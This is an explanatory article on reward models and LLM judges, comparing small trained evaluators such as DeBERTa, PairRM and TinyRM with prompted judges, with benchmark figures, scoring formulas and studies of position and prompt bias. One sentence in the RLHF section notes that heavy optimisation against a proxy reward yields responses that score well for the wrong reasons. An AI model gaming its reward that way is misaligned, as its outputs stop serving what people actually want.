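# Small trained reward models and large language model judges: how well each agrees with human preferences

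## Reward models, language model judges and human preferences

An automatic evaluator is a program that estimates how good an AI system's response is, or which of several responses is best, without asking a person each time. Two kinds are widely used. A reward model is a neural network trained on records of past preferences. Each record contains a question, two answers, and which answer a person preferred. Some of the best-known small reward models have about 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), which is tiny by current standards. The other kind is a general large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT or Gemini, given a written prompt that explains how to judge. Both are used in place of human judgment, so the first thing to know about either is how often it agrees with people.

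### One pair of responses, three verdicts

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models from preferences, gives two possible replies to a user who writes to a chatbot in a panic about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply first acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests one practice run, one or two points for the audience to remember, and rest. The replies give much the same advice but differ in tone, and nobody has a good rule for scoring tone.

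A preference pair, the basic unit of data in this field, consists of a message, two replies and a person's choice of the better reply. It doesn't include the reason for the choice, and often doesn't show how close the choice was. The choice also depends on who makes it, since someone who finds sympathy from a chatbot grating would reject a warm reply that another person prefers.

A small trained reward model scores replies without explaining its scores. One open example is OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), which has about 400 million parameters according to *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025). It takes the user's message and one reply and outputs a single score, then does the same for the other reply. In an invented example, a warm reply might get 1.8 and a blunt one 0.6. The scores have no units, but a standard formula turns the gap between them into a probability of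 preference. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for automatic judges, applies the usual rule that the reply with the higher score wins. If the model's owner would rather reward brevity than warmth, someone has to retrain it on different pairs of replies.

An LLM judge gets a single prompt containing the user's message, both replies, and instructions on what to look for. In the prompt that Lambert reprints, the judge answers A or B for the better response, or C for a tie. For the panicking user, the output could be a few sentences on how the second reply acknowledges the user's distress and narrows the task down, followed by B. How much the judge writes depends on the prompt. In one *JudgeBench* set-up, the judge states only which response it prefers. In another, it writes its own answer to the question, analyses both responses, and then decides. Changing the criterion takes one more line in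 the prompt, but the judge's verdicts may not follow that line.

### What people use evaluators for

Some jobs, such as ranking whole systems, need far more verdicts than people could give. On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better output. To get a similar ranking without waiting for votes, Li and colleagues picked 500 hard prompts from the site and had GPT-4 compare each model's output with that of a fixed baseline. According to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which reused their set-up, the results agreed more closely with the site's human votes than other common automatic benchmarks did. Companies do something similar with their own products. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) ran evaluators over 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent to find those containing an error, such as a failed booking,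 and compared the results with human reviewers' labels.

Developers also use evaluators to choose among candidate responses. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can select training data in the same way. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes methods in which a reward model ranks a language model's own outputs and developers then fine-tune the language model on the best ones.

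Reward models are used most heavily in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. People label pairs only in the second step, so all the scores in the third come from the reward model. Because those scores are at best a proxy for what people want, too much optimisation can lead to responses that score well for the wrong reasons.

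An evaluator that works for one of these purposes may therefore fail at another. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, evaluated more than 100 reward models on a new benchmark and tested whether the scores predicted performance in use. The scores correlated strongly with performance in best-of-N sampling. For RLHF, choosing the top-scoring model was not enough to ensure good results, which could fall significantly when the reward model and the language model being trained came from different model families.

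### Why agreement with people is the usual test

There is no answer key for the two replies to the panicking user. The evaluator is supposed to predict human preference, so researchers collect human choices on a set of pairs and count how often the evaluator makes the same ones. *Replacing Judges with Juries* treats the votes on Chatbot Arena as ground truth. The best-known study of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), used judgments from 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users, and found that strong models agreed with people about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

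Malik and colleagues object that preference labels are subjective, and that a benchmark built on them turns one group's taste into a target for everyone. They built most of their own benchmark from items where one response is right and the others are wrong. In one part, prompts include a constraint, such as answering without the letter u, and a small program checks which response obeyed it. This approach works for constraints and mathematics but does little to assess tone, which accounts for much of the difference between chatbot replies.

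A second complication is that the preference labels sometimes come from language models instead of people. Human labels cost money, and Zhong and colleagues trace how developers came to replace some of them with labels from LLMs. An early example is a 2022 assistant by Bai and colleagues. Its reward model learned helpfulness from human labels and harmlessness from labels produced by a language model. A reward model trained this way may agree more with its AI labellers than with any human, so a high agreement figure means little unless the reader knows whose labels were used.

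### Size, training and output

The two main types of language model are decoders and encoders. A decoder, such as GPT or Llama, reads text from left to right and writes by predicting what comes next. An encoder, such as DeBERTa or the newer ModernBERT, processes each word using the text both before and after it, and does not write text. Pan argues that this makes encoders an efficient base for small reward models, but notes that large decoders now dominate the field.

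A reward model can be built from an encoder or a decoder. Developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs a single score. A decoder modified this way no longer generates text. Some reward models take two responses at once and choose between them instead of scoring each one. Pan's reward models do this by filling in the blank at the end of a sentence to name the better response.

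Authors use terms more loosely for evaluators that write text. In the strict sense, an LLM judge is a general model that follows a prompt and has had no training for judging. A generative reward model is a language model that developers have trained on preferences and that writes out a judgement before its verdict. Many authors treat the two as one category. Lambert has a section headed "Generative Reward Modeling (a.k.a. LLM-as-a-judge)", and Zhong and colleagues put prompted general models and specially trained ones under the same heading. This does no harm for most purposes, but it hides the relevant difference when the question is what training on preferences adds.

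The newest type is the decision model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines it as a classifier that answers a question about a text only by giving probabilities over a fixed set of permitted answers. *Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026), written by engineers at the model-sharing company, gives the example of a customer who complains of a double charge. The questions are which team should handle the message and how urgent it is, and neither requires an answer in prose. For a preference pair, the question would be which response is better, and the permitted answers would be the first, the second and perhaps a tie.

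| Evaluator | Size (parameters) | Trained on preferences? | Writes text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model | 0.4 billion | Yes | No |
| Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Yes | No |
| Reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Yes | No |
| Generative reward model | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Large general model prompted as a judge, such as GPT-4 | Large, often unpublished | Not for judging | Yes |
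| Small local model prompted to pick a letter | 1.7 billion in one example | Not for judging | No, only the letter |
| Decision model | Varies; 27 billion for Perplexity's Decider | Not necessarily | No |

The three columns describe separate properties, though people often assume that small evaluators are trained and output only a score, while large ones are prompted and write text. The 70-billion-parameter reward model has the same kind of training as the DeBERTa one and also outputs a single number, but it is about 175 times the size and well above 8 billion parameters, a sensible upper limit for "small". Malik and colleagues trained reward models on both the 8-billion and the 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, which comes close to varying size alone. The larger one picked the best of four responses more reliably, with an overall score of 76.1 against 72.8. The gain is real but modest for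 nearly nine times the parameters.

The pattern also has exceptions among small models. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) takes a general model with 1.7 billion parameters, without further training, and blocks every output except the letters A to E. The most probable letter is the answer, which requires one pass through the network instead of one per word. Tahir warns that, without extra training, the probabilities reflect the model's confidence about the next piece of text and may be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *An Alternative LLM-as-a-Judge Local Pipeline for Better Stability and Batch Scaling* (Ralev, 2026) describes a similar change to a judge running on local hardware. The old version had to write out a structured record for every item; the new one compares the probability of "yes" with the probability of "no". Ralev reports fewer failed runs and no loss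 of quality. Whether an evaluator writes out text is therefore partly a setting that its user can change quickly, unlike its size or training.

In the table's training column, "Not for judging" means that nobody trained the model to compare responses. Human preferences have still shaped the general models that people prompt as judges, because nearly every chatbot model has been through RLHF or something like it.

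A DeBERTa reward model and GPT-4 differ in size, training and output, so readers cannot tell from the gap between their results which of these differences caused it.

### How the field got here

Reward models came out of RLHF. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people label pairs of behaviour sequences from a learning agent and trained a model on the labels to supply the reward. Other researchers applied the method to summarisation and to answering questions from web pages, and in 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied it to following instructions in general. Some of that work produced public datasets, which volunteers in the OpenAssistant project used. OpenAssistant released *reward-model-deberta-v3-large* in January 2023, and its training data included OpenAI's summarisation and web-answer comparisons. The second version followed on 1 February and added Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness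 and harmlessness. Anyone could now download a working reward model small enough to run on a single ordinary graphics card.

GPT-4 was released in spring 2023, and by June the MT-Bench paper had proposed using it and other strong models to judge chatbots. Mixed forms, which are language models trained specifically to judge, followed almost at once. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several from 2023, including PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus. Training methods have since become more elaborate. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a progression from careful prompting to fine-tuning on examples of good judgements, and then to reinforcement learning that rewards the judge when its verdict matches a known label.

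Decision models began to spread rapidly in September 2026, when the company TypeSafe released Jev. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by TypeSafe's founder, presents it as a model that gives up writing text in exchange for speed and for probabilities that match how often it is right. Perplexity released a competing model within weeks. In October, OpenAI made its Decisions API, built on the general model GPT-6 Luna, generally available. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the service as a tool for questions with bounded answers. Google entered the market in November with its Gemini Decisions API (Deutscher, 2026, *Google enters decision model market with Gemini Decisions API*). Like the DeBERTa models of early 2023, these products take in text and return numbers, but users can change the question with every request, whereas a DeBERTa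 model always answers the same one.

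## How a small trained model scores a response

A DeBERTa reward model scores every response by the same criterion, which training has fixed in the network's parameters. The model turns text into a score in only a few steps, and these steps explain most of what a user can and cannot do with the score.

### From text to a number

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the message and the response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It joins them into one sequence, with a marker between the two parts and another at the front. Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using all the others. In the warm reply to the panicking user, the vector for "rest" ends up reflecting both the user's distress and the advice around it.

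By this point the encoder has already learned a good deal about language. Developers usually hide some of the words in ordinary text and train the network to recover them from the words on either side, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. DeBERTa-v3 was trained differently. A second network replaced some words with plausible alternatives, and the encoder had to spot the replacements. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) still uses this second method, for new encoders with as few as 31 million parameters. Adapting an encoder to a new task, with a small extra layer on top, typically takes only a few thousand labelled examples, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. Developers use far more for preferences. Pan, for example, trained one chat model on about 182,000 pairs.

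The encoder's output is one vector per token, and the score needs a single vector. A common solution is to keep only the vector of the marker at the front, which has drawn on every other token in every layer and can serve as a summary. Averaging all the vectors also works. This step is called pooling. The extra layer then multiplies each number in the pooled vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write the core of the calculation for a message x and a response y as

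$$h = \text{Encoder}(x, y), \qquad r = w^\top h$$

where h is the pooled vector, w the list of weights and r the score. Other classifiers work in much the same way. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (2026) puts a layer with five outputs on ModernBERT, one for each class of sentiment. A reward model has one output.

### From two scores to a probability

The training data contain choices and no scores, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which statisticians have long applied to ranking sports teams. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, set out the reasoning. Give each option a positive number u, its utility, and assume that people choose an option in proportion to its share of the total. The probability of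 choosing A over B is then u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)). A network's output can be negative, so let the score r be the logarithm of the utility. Substituting and dividing through gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, their utilities are 3.32 and 1.49, and A's share of the total is 0.69. The right-hand form gives the same answer using only the 0.8 difference between the scores.

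The standard measure of error in training, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss is 1.17. An optimiser changes the weights, usually including those inside the encoder, to lower the average loss. For each pair, the pressure to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's equals one minus the probability of that choice. It is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, and it falls to 0.05 once the chosen response leads by 3 points. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore influence the weights most, and some of those pairs were labelled carelessly.

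Sports teams play many matches, and Sun and colleagues point out that the 130 models on Chatbot Arena averaged over 26,000 each, from more than 1.7 million votes. A response usually appears in just one comparison, which is too few to estimate its strength separately. The network instead has to predict strength from the text, much as an analyst might rate a new team from its line-up and budget. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can recover the true differences in reward this way, given enough data and a true reward that varies smoothly.

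Sun and colleagues also argue that the formula is optional, because picking the best response only requires scores in the right order, not exact probabilities. An ordinary classifier, trained to label each response separately as chosen or rejected, can provide that order too. They compared the two methods over more than 12,000 training runs and found the classifier a workable alternative.

### Why one score on its own means little

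Adding 10 to every score would leave the gaps between scores unchanged, along with the probabilities and the loss. The amount added could also vary by prompt, because both responses in a training pair normally answer the same one. A model could therefore add 5 to every response about cooking and subtract 5 from every response about tax without changing the loss. So a score of 2 for a recipe and −1 for tax advice doesn't show that the recipe is the better response.

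EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a small open model from 2026, comes with an example prompt about what causes the seasons. A response that explains the tilt of the Earth's axis scores −1.09, and one that claims the Earth moves closer to the Sun in summer scores −2.31. Both scores are negative, even though the first response is right. The formula turns the gap of 1.22 into a probability of 0.77. EvalForge found on held-out pairs that such probabilities were slightly too high, so it first divides every gap by 1.167, which gives 0.74. It warns users not to average scores over a dataset, compare them across prompts or set a pass mark. These warnings don't apply to ranking several responses to one prompt, as in best-of-N sampling.

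A model trained on ratings with a fixed scale can also give scores on a fixed scale. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) presents PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model that was trained on ratings from 1 to 5 and outputs scores from 0 to 1. The ratings compare each answer with a reference answer, so someone has to supply a reference for every question.

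### One response at a time: OpenAssistant's DeBERTa

OpenAssistant's model follows the steps above and reads each response separately. *Reward model trained from human feedback*, OpenAssistant's page for the first version, reports accuracy that differs sharply by dataset. The large DeBERTa model picked the preferred response in 61.1% of pairs of answers based on web pages, 72.2% of pairs of summaries, and 99.9% of pairs in a synthetic dataset. A smaller DeBERTa model scored 59.1%, 66.8% and 99.9% on the same datasets.

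Oprea and Bâra tested the second version against nine other models on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. It came first with 72% accuracy, just ahead of two reward models of about 7 billion parameters, at 70% and 69%. It had an advantage because OpenAssistant had already trained it on those dialogues. Accuracy rose to 83% when Oprea and Bâra gave the scoring layer four extra numbers for each response: its length, a toxicity score, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. That gain is surprisingly large, since the encoder could extract most of this information from the text itself, and it needs to be replicated independently before anyone relies on it.

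Results on less familiar material are much worse. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of pairs with one clearly better response, reports that the second version scored the better response higher in 83.2% of ordinary chat pairs but only 22.8% of trick questions (random guessing would get 50%). Many of the wrong responses to the trick questions are fluent answers to a slightly different instruction. On mathematics, the model scored the reference solution above a wrong solution written by a version of GPT-4 only 4.3% of the time, most likely because it strongly prefers the style of machine-written solutions.

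The programming tests have 164 pairs of working and buggy code for each language. The DeBERTa model got every Python pair right and all but one of the C++ pairs wrong. Neither a model that could tell working code from broken code nor one that guessed would do that, so some small regularity in the text must have decided nearly every pair, unless the testing software is to blame. The software could be to blame, because Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes another reward model that scored 0.429, 0.476 or 0.480 on the same data depending on how many texts the computer processed together. It traces the problem to the models' own code and names DeBERTa's among the causes.

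### What the labels record

The same OpenAssistant network reached 99.9% accuracy on synthetic preference data and 61.1% on another dataset, so the difference must come from the data. In a typical synthetic set, a stronger model writes one answer and a weaker model writes the other, and the stronger model's answer is labelled as preferred without anyone comparing the two. OpenAssistant suspected that a "surface pattern" made these pairs trivial to separate, and the smaller model's equally good result supports this. An encoder can learn to recognise which of two models wrote a text without learning anything about what people like, so near-perfect accuracy on preference data is a reason to inspect the data before concluding that the model is good.

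Human labels are harder to predict, partly because people often choose between two poor options. In one of Anthropic's dialogues, a user wants pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The preferred reply suggests tricking someone gullible into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling the victim's locker with dog mess. Another annotator could easily have chosen the other way. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are closer in quality, which seems right. Some of the missing 30 or 40 points are therefore out of reach for any model.

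Labels from a larger model avoid much of this noise. EvalForge trained its model on 60,700 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which a language model judged the responses. On held-out pairs from the same collection, it agreed with the language model's judgments 70.3% of the time, against 60.1% for OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, a model more than twice as large. Neither figure measures agreement with people. EvalForge also collected 15 blind votes from one person, and its model matched 6 of them. Fifteen votes are too few to show much, but EvalForge is right not to present the model as a stand-in for anyone's preferences.

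A small model trained on such labels is in effect a copy of an LLM judge that is cheaper to run but reproduces the judge's errors. Wang, Dong and colleagues also note in *HelpSteer2* that providers of proprietary models restrict commercial use of data derived from them. Developers with a commercial product may have to pay for human labels for that reason alone. Some projects combine human and LLM labels, as Skywork-Reward-V2 later did on a large scale.

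### Both responses together: PairRM

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, argue that scoring responses separately misses small differences. Good models often produce responses of similar quality, and even people find it hard to grade one without seeing the other. Their ranker, PairRanker, puts the message and both responses into one sequence, with a marker before each part, so the encoder can relate a sentence in the first response directly to its counterpart in the second. A small network then combines the message's vector with each response's vector to produce two scores, and the difference between them determines which response ranks higher.

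When a model reads two responses at once, its verdict can depend on which comes first, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to make the model more consistent. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of responses. Scoring eleven responses separately takes eleven runs, but comparing every pair takes 55, or 110 if each pair is run in both orders. Keeping a current winner and comparing it with each remaining response in turn takes only ten comparisons.

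The evidence that reading two responses together helps comes from a test on 11 models' responses. PairRanker's ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's, against 0.41 for the best method that scored responses separately. Jiang and colleagues used ChatGPT's ranking instead of human raters' because they couldn't afford a large human study. The training labels also came from a formula rather than people, based on which response in each pair was closer to a reference answer.

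PairRM, the reward model that followed in November 2023, uses the same design with different training data. LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)* lists six training sets and calls them all human preference data, although UltraFeedback and a synthetic set are not. PairRM agreed with the labels on 59.1% of pairs in the Auto-J test set, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4. PairRM's results there ranged from 52.8% on exam questions to 62.5% on language-processing tasks. On a set about helpful, honest and harmless answers (HHH), PairRM scored 84.6% and GPT-4 scored 88.7%. On human votes from MT-Bench, where random guessing would score 34.3%, PairRM scored 59.0% and GPT-4 scored 63.9%.

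PairRM uses the same 0.4-billion-parameter encoder as OpenAssistant's model, so *RewardBench* allows a comparison at equal size:

| Test material | OpenAssistant DeBERTa, version 2 (%) | PairRM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues, helpfulness | 70.9 | 64.8 |
| Anthropic dialogues, harmlessness | 56.4 | 49.2 |
| Summaries | 76.7 | 71.2 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| HHH | 52.0 | 83.7 |
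| Ordinary chat | 83.2 | 90.2 |
| Trick questions in chat | 22.8 | 52.2 |
| Safety | 75.1 | 40.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 34.0 | 49.0 |

PairRM does better on chat and worse on safety. On 100 prompts that invited offensive content, it ranked the refusal higher only once. The two models differ in training data as well as design, so the table can't show how much joint reading contributed.

### A blank to fill in: TinyRM

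Pan's TinyRM models, from July 2025, also take both responses as input, but they have no separate scoring layer. The input gives an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", then the two responses as choice 0 and choice 1, then a sentence naming the better choice with its number left blank. The model predicts the missing number, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 serve as its judgment. The encoder, ModernBERT, was originally trained to fill in missing words, so this format matches its earlier training. Pan first tried the usual design, with a pooled vector and a scoring layer, and then a version that labelled every token. Pan reports that both did clearly worse but gives no figures.

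Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, and one generalist on all the data together. The results on RewardBench are accuracies in per cent:

| Evaluator | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, three large specialists | 0.4 billion each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, three small specialists | 0.15 billion each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
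| TinyRM, one generalist | 0.4 billion | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, version 2 | 0.4 billion | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Unpublished | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

Three TinyRM specialists, each tested only on its own subject, averaged 86.4, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading general model of 2024. On reasoning, a specialist slightly beat a reward model 175 times its size. To get these results, a user would have to know the subject of every pair in advance. The generalist scored almost 11 points lower, behind even the small specialists. Pan also tried to merge the specialists by averaging their weights, but this didn't work.

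The best training method differed by subject too. For reasoning, Pan used DoRA, which learns a compact adjustment to the existing weights instead of changing them all freely. The chat specialist did best with 26 of its layers frozen, and further training on ordinary conversations raised its accuracy to 83.9%. Pan found these settings through an automated search, so the results may be inflated if the search used the benchmark to choose them.

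Pan acknowledges that TinyRM saw both responses at once. The official test doesn't allow this for standard reward models, which score each response alone. Prompted judges such as Claude see both, as does PairRM, which *RewardBench* lists in a separate category. The difference therefore weakens TinyRM's lead over the OpenAssistant model but has little effect on its tie with Claude.

In the chat column, Pan merges RewardBench's ordinary and difficult chat questions into one weighted average, and reports 82.8 for the OpenAssistant model. *RewardBench* published scores of 83.2 on the ordinary questions and 22.8 on the difficult ones for the same model, which average about 49 if every question counts equally. A later run of the benchmark may explain part of the difference, but Pan's weighting probably gives the difficult questions very little influence. If so, all the chat scores in the table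 overstate how well the models judge chat responses.

### What a short window cuts off

An encoder handles a limited number of tokens, and the software drops the rest. EvalForge's limit is 512 tokens for the message and response together, and the software cuts the end of the response first. In 39% of its held-out pairs, at least one response combined with its message exceeded this limit. Such a model could give a high score to a solution that goes wrong in its last line. PairRM allows 1,224 tokens for the message and 412 for each response. The response limit is roughly 300 English words, which many chatbot replies now exceed.

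Cutting responses short may matter less than it seems. When EvalForge tested its model with 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.5%. But it had trained the model on 512 tokens, so the test doesn't show what a model could learn from complete responses. EvalForge tried to train one on them, but each pass through the data would have taken 9 to 12 hours instead of 1.7, and the run crashed before saving anything.

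Newer encoders have mostly removed the limit on input length. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained ModernBERT on 2 trillion tokens of text with a window of 8,192 tokens, enough for the message and two long responses. *ModernELECTRA* reaches the same length in much smaller models by training first on 512-token passages and then on longer ones.

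## How a prompted language model judges a response

An LLM judge gets its criterion from the prompt and generates its verdict one token at a time, like any other text. The verdict can change with details unrelated to the responses, such as the wording of the prompt.

### From prompt to verdict

A judge prompt for comparing the two replies to the panicking user, the blunt one (A) and the warm one (B), can be very short. One version in *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of prompt sensitivity, contains a question about which response to the query is better and ends with "Answer A or B only." Longer prompts add criteria, a reference answer or a few example pairs with their correct verdicts.

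After processing the prompt, the judge assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives 0.62 to B, 0.31 to A and the rest to other tokens. The program can take the more probable letter, B, or rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1, which gives the warm reply 0.67. That number resembles the probability from a DeBERTa model's scores, except that nobody has fitted it to human choices. When the prompt asks for an explanation first, the verdict also depends on the explanation, and the program has to find the letter at the end of the output.

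This last step rarely fails with current models. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) sent 129,770 requests to five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and only 27 replies were still unreadable after a retry.

A setting called temperature controls how often the judge writes a token other than the most probable one. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts five times and measured kappa, the agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at 0.7.

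### One response, two responses or a rubric

Asking a judge to choose between two responses most closely matches the format of a preference pair. A judge can also score a single response, for example from 0 to 100, using a short description of what each range of scores means. This suits logs from a live product, where each message has only one response. But the judge has to apply the same scale in every call without a second response for comparison. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges were less consistent when they scored answers separately than when they chose between them, and attributes this to a poorly calibrated internal scale.

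A rubric breaks quality into several criteria, such as correctness and clarity. The judge can score one criterion per request or the whole rubric in a single request. Separate requests are meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three judges with both methods on the same 5,003 combinations of response and criterion. Whole-rubric requests raised each judge's overall accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The two larger gains came from a single set of learner essays, and without that set, those two judges were slightly less accurate with whole-rubric requests than with separate ones.

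Individual verdicts changed much more than the averages did. Switching format changed 24% of the verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, 12% from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 23% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Rerunning identical whole-rubric requests on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12% respectively, so more than half of the changes were probably ordinary noise. That noise is a bigger concern than the format for anyone who acts on single verdicts.

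### Judging both orders

A pairwise prompt has to put one response first, and many judges favour a position to some degree. The standard repair is to run each pair twice with the responses swapped. In the example above, the warm reply came second and got 0.67. Suppose it gets only 0.45 when it comes first:

| Order | Warm reply | Blunt reply | Letter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt first, warm second | 0.67 | 0.33 | B (warm) |
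| Warm first, blunt second | 0.45 | 0.55 | B (blunt) |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.44 | |

The judge is biased towards the reply shown second. Each reply is shown second once, so the bias largely cancels, and the average over both orders favours the warm reply by a small margin. A user who sees only the letter the judge picks each time has one vote for each reply and records a tie. Averaging keeps more information, but the tie rule works with any judge and shows which pairs the judge can't separate.

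In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight sets of labelled response pairs. Averaging over both orders of each pair raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% and helped on every set except LLMBar, where accuracy fell from 48.3% to 45.6%. LLMBar, the source of some of RewardBench's trick questions, uses pairs in which the worse response looks better. Position bias had partly masked the judges' preference for longer answers, and averaging corrects only for order, so that preference had more effect once the position bias was removed.

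### How much the prompt matters

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared judges with human votes on 16,038 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the votes 66.5% of the time with a prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 62.8% with one from AlpacaEval. With so many votes, a gap of almost four points is unlikely to be due to chance.

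Which prompt worked better depended on the judge. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash both scored higher with the AlpacaEval prompt (65.3% and 65.0%) than with the Arena-Hard prompt (64.3% and 63.0%). A result for "GPT-4o-mini as a judge" therefore means little without the prompt, and a ranking of judges under one shared prompt may partly reflect which models that prompt suits.

The gap was much wider on mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the correct solution 86% of the time with the Arena-Hard prompt and 63% with the AlpacaEval prompt. With the usual Arena-Hard prompt, the judge has to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, while with the usual AlpacaEval prompt it only has to give a preference. A judge that has worked out the answer can check the responses against it, which helps on math problems but is little help in judging the tone of a chat reply.

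Even prompts meant to be equivalent produce different verdicts. Subasic and colleagues rewrote each judge prompt four ways and tested the versions on five models. For example, the criterion was "understandable" in one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. Kappa was 0.89 when identical prompts were rerun and 0.24 across the rewordings, although the averages in the paper's results table put the second figure at 0.40. Judgements of whether a response was factually correct or supported by evidence changed less than judgements of how interesting or specific it was.

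Some of that fall is reasonable. A response can be understandable without being clear and easy, and people who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. On scales with many points, the version of kappa in the results table also treats a 7 and an 8 as complete disagreement. But kappa falls by only about 0.1 when people follow reworded instructions, and the judges were unstable on yes-or-no questions too.

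*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a smaller test with a similar result. Two judges compared pairs of responses to ten questions, repeating each comparison 20 times under each of two prompts. The majority winner changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. One prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

Subasic and colleagues found no prompt wording that worked best everywhere. They recommend combining verdicts from several prompts. A selective version of this method gave 86% of the full benefit while using about twice the computation of a single prompt.

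### Why a repeatable judge can still be wrong

A judge that always gives the same score is not necessarily reliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two small judges that run on local hardware, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each judge scored 300 responses three times from 0 to 100 under the same rubric, and nine people scored the same responses.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
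|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

The more repeatable judge agreed less with people on both measures. Both judges' scores correlated fairly well with the human scores on factual questions (0.59 and 0.68), but hardly at all on writing (0.16 and 0.13).

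Repeating a measurement reveals only the part of the error that changes between runs. A judge that always picked the longer response would be perfectly consistent but wrong whenever people preferred the shorter one. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction in statistical terms, with random variation shrinking steadily as a judge repeats its evaluations while a residual bias remains. Averaging many runs therefore brings the result closer to the judge's typical verdict, which may not be close to people's.

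Tiwari's exact figures may not carry over to other material. A very small GPT-2 model wrote all the responses, and their median length was 77 characters. The nine people also agreed with one another surprisingly closely for open-ended answers, with an average correlation of 0.967.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a similar gap between an LLM judge and human readers for short stories by more capable models. The judge preferred the story from a reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs, while people did so 55.2% of the time. The judge agreed with the human readers on only 64.9% of choices. It also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences.

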